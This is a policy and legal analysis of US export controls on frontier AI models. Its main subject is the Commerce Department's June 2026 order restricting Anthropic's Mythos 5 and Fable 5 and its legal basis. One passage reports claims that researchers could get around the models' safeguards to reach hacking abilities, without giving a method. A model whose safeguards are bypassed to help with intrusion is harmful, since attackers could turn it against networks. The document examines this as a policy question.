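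This closed an obvious loophole but could also have covered some harmless models. The preamble said that closed models "less powerful" than the best open one would be exempt, but the regulatory text compared training operations, not abilities. Read literally, it would have counted the large model's training even for a distilled copy too weak to pose a risk. The company could have asked BIS for a ruling, and the rule allowed exporters to rely on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

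### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. But much of the rule was about chips, so those complaints are weak evidence about entry 4E091.

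The formal repeal took another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that it deleted entry 4E091. The new rule confirms that the government never enforced the earlier one, so there is no record of what the entry would have cost, how often BIS would have refused a license or whether officials could have estimated N.

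### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump's order disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Fable 5 had been available for three days. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

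The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so that evening it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't restrict.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach hacking abilities the safeguards were meant to block. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He didn't explain why these two models made that likely.

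Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had described the evidence only verbally, that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The Peak Buzz's *Anthropic cuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access following government order* reports that Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one such model. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new models, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

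Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts. At least one security researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. According to another report, from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

### How the restrictions ended

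On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he waived the license requirement on Mythos 5 for an attached list of organizations, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. He added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not say what these were. The waiver covered foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using, remained restricted.

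Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods ending up with someone they weren't meant for. The word "now" suggests that something had changed since June 12, but the government didn't say what.

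The answer matters for how a law should treat safeguards. If BIS was satisfied because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, then BIS was judging the models as supplied, safeguards included. President Biden's 2023 order took the opposite approach and covered dangerous models however well their developers had protected them. If BIS had instead decided that the models' abilities were less unusual than it first thought, better safeguards would not help the next developer in the same position.

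### Whether access is an export

Both episodes used export-control law, but they applied it to different things.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a license | Sending closed weights abroad | Giving foreigners access to two named models |
| How a model came under control | 10^26 training operations | The Commerce Secretary's decision |
| Use over the internet | Unrestricted | Restricted |
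| A US developer's foreign employees | Exempt | Restricted until June 26 for Mythos 5 and June 30 for Fable 5 |
| Time to comply | Four months | None |

The 2025 entry would not have helped Commerce in June 2026 even if it had been in force, because it expressly left people around the world free to use the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. Lutnick relied on two other provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

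The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have read to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

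The order's treatment of foreigners inside the United States has a similar problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreign national on US soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it is a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access alone is not a release.

The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gives away part of the technology if a foreign company can use the answers to train a similar one, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backward from an ordinary program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. Distillation may have become more routine than this comparison implies. Still, Lutnick's letter applied to a customer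 who asked one question as well as to a company that collected millions of answers, so the distillation argument supports a much narrower order.

The provision on military intelligence also fits poorly, because it applies to a list of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled goods. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no such goods.

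Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce could make the same claim again.

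### Any sensitive ability, or only added risk

Even if Commerce had clear authority, it would need a way to decide which models to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. A capability-based approach would control any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. An incremental-risk approach would control a model only if it let an adversary do materially more than they could with tools already available.

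Anthropic argued from incremental risk that if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 would deny an adversary very little. On the capability-based view, this is irrelevant because the ability is dangerous in any model. But a government applying that view consistently would also have restricted GPT-5.5, if Anthropic's description of it was right. The order named only Anthropic's models, so either officials thought these models could do something others couldn't, or they were responding to the one report they had received.

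Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both approaches. Controlling an ability that is available everywhere burdens US companies and their allies without stopping a determined adversary. But nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is new in some dangerous way may act too late.

The argument about acting too late is much stronger for weights than for access. Anthropic cut off its users within hours of receiving the letter, which no developer could have done with published weights. While a closed model stays online, an adversary can use it to find software flaws or collect answers for distillation, and the developer can't undo that. But each further day of access adds only a day's worth of such use, so the government could have taken a few days to check the evidence without risking a permanent loss of control of the model.

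Anthropic's comparison also has a weakness. GPT-5.5 is a closed model from an American company, so the government could restrict it just as it restricted Fable 5. If officials had to excuse each closed model because the other was available, they could never restrict either. A comparison with open models avoids this problem because the government can't restrict weights that are already published. The 2025 rule used that comparison, exempting closed models only when the best open model was at least as strong.

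Hoefer also points out that the capability-based approach is far easier to administer, since officials only have to show that a model has the ability. To judge added risk, they must know what every other important model can currently do, and he questions whether the agencies know this. He sees this as a "quiet institutional gravity" toward the broader, capability-based approach. CAISI already tests leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards removed. Hoefer thinks the missing piece is a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

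### Notice and speed

The 2025 rule gave companies good notice. A developer could count its operations in advance, read the exemptions and ask for a ruling. BIS allowed time for public comments and set a date for compliance. The preamble did not match the text of the rule, but a company could see this flaw and ask BIS to fix it.

Anthropic had no warning, and other developers could not tell whether their models might be next. The government did not publish the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick with questions about what they called "a significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier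 Model Export Controls*, 2026).

In the order's defense, it could respond to something people discovered after a model's release. BIS spent about a year preparing the 2025 rule, and counting training operations would not have revealed that a model's safeguards were weak. If the danger had been real and urgent, a letter that took effect the same day would have been the better tool. People keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of finished models, which makes the case for emergency powers hard to dismiss. But that case doesn't explain why the order covered every foreign national, or why the government published so little after the emergency ended.

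Mayer Brown suggests a possible middle course. BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control but hasn't yet placed on its regular list. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a control there that applied to every developer. Companies would then know the threshold, and BIS could still act faster than it did in 2025.

### What 18 days cost

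The order harmed many people it wasn't aimed at. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and said that each day without the model eroded the company's ability to survive. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a group of security experts who wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". People who protect networks use the same skills as people who attack them, so a control on hacking ability also affects the defenders.

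There may also be longer-term damage. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls deprive US companies of the sales that fund their next products and push buyers toward other suppliers. A CEPA analysis describes European anger at the order and gains for Chinese competitors. These effects are plausible, but 18 days is a short time and nobody has measured them. Legion and the security experts also had reasons to stress the harm.

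The benefits are even harder to assess. The government has not said that the order prevented any particular misuse, perhaps for classified reasons. Much of the harm came from Anthropic's inability to identify the people the order targeted. A company that can't tell foreign users from American ones has to cut off everyone to comply with a rule against serving foreigners. The June 26 waiver avoided this by listing approved organizations, which are much easier to verify than the nationalities of millions of users.

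### What BIS has published since

The next published export control relevant to advanced AI, the rule of November 2026, controls computing hardware rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing limits on chips.

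Unlike the letter to Anthropic, the November rule has a published threshold. A company needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to firms based in China or certain other countries. Because the rule controls the chips that make remote access possible, BIS can regulate that access without having to argue that using a computer over the internet is itself an export.

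The same rule deleted entry 4E091 without replacing it with another control on model weights. Developers now have only the letters to Anthropic as guidance on which abilities would lead Commerce to restrict a model, and the letters don't include a test result, a compute figure or a list of forbidden abilities.
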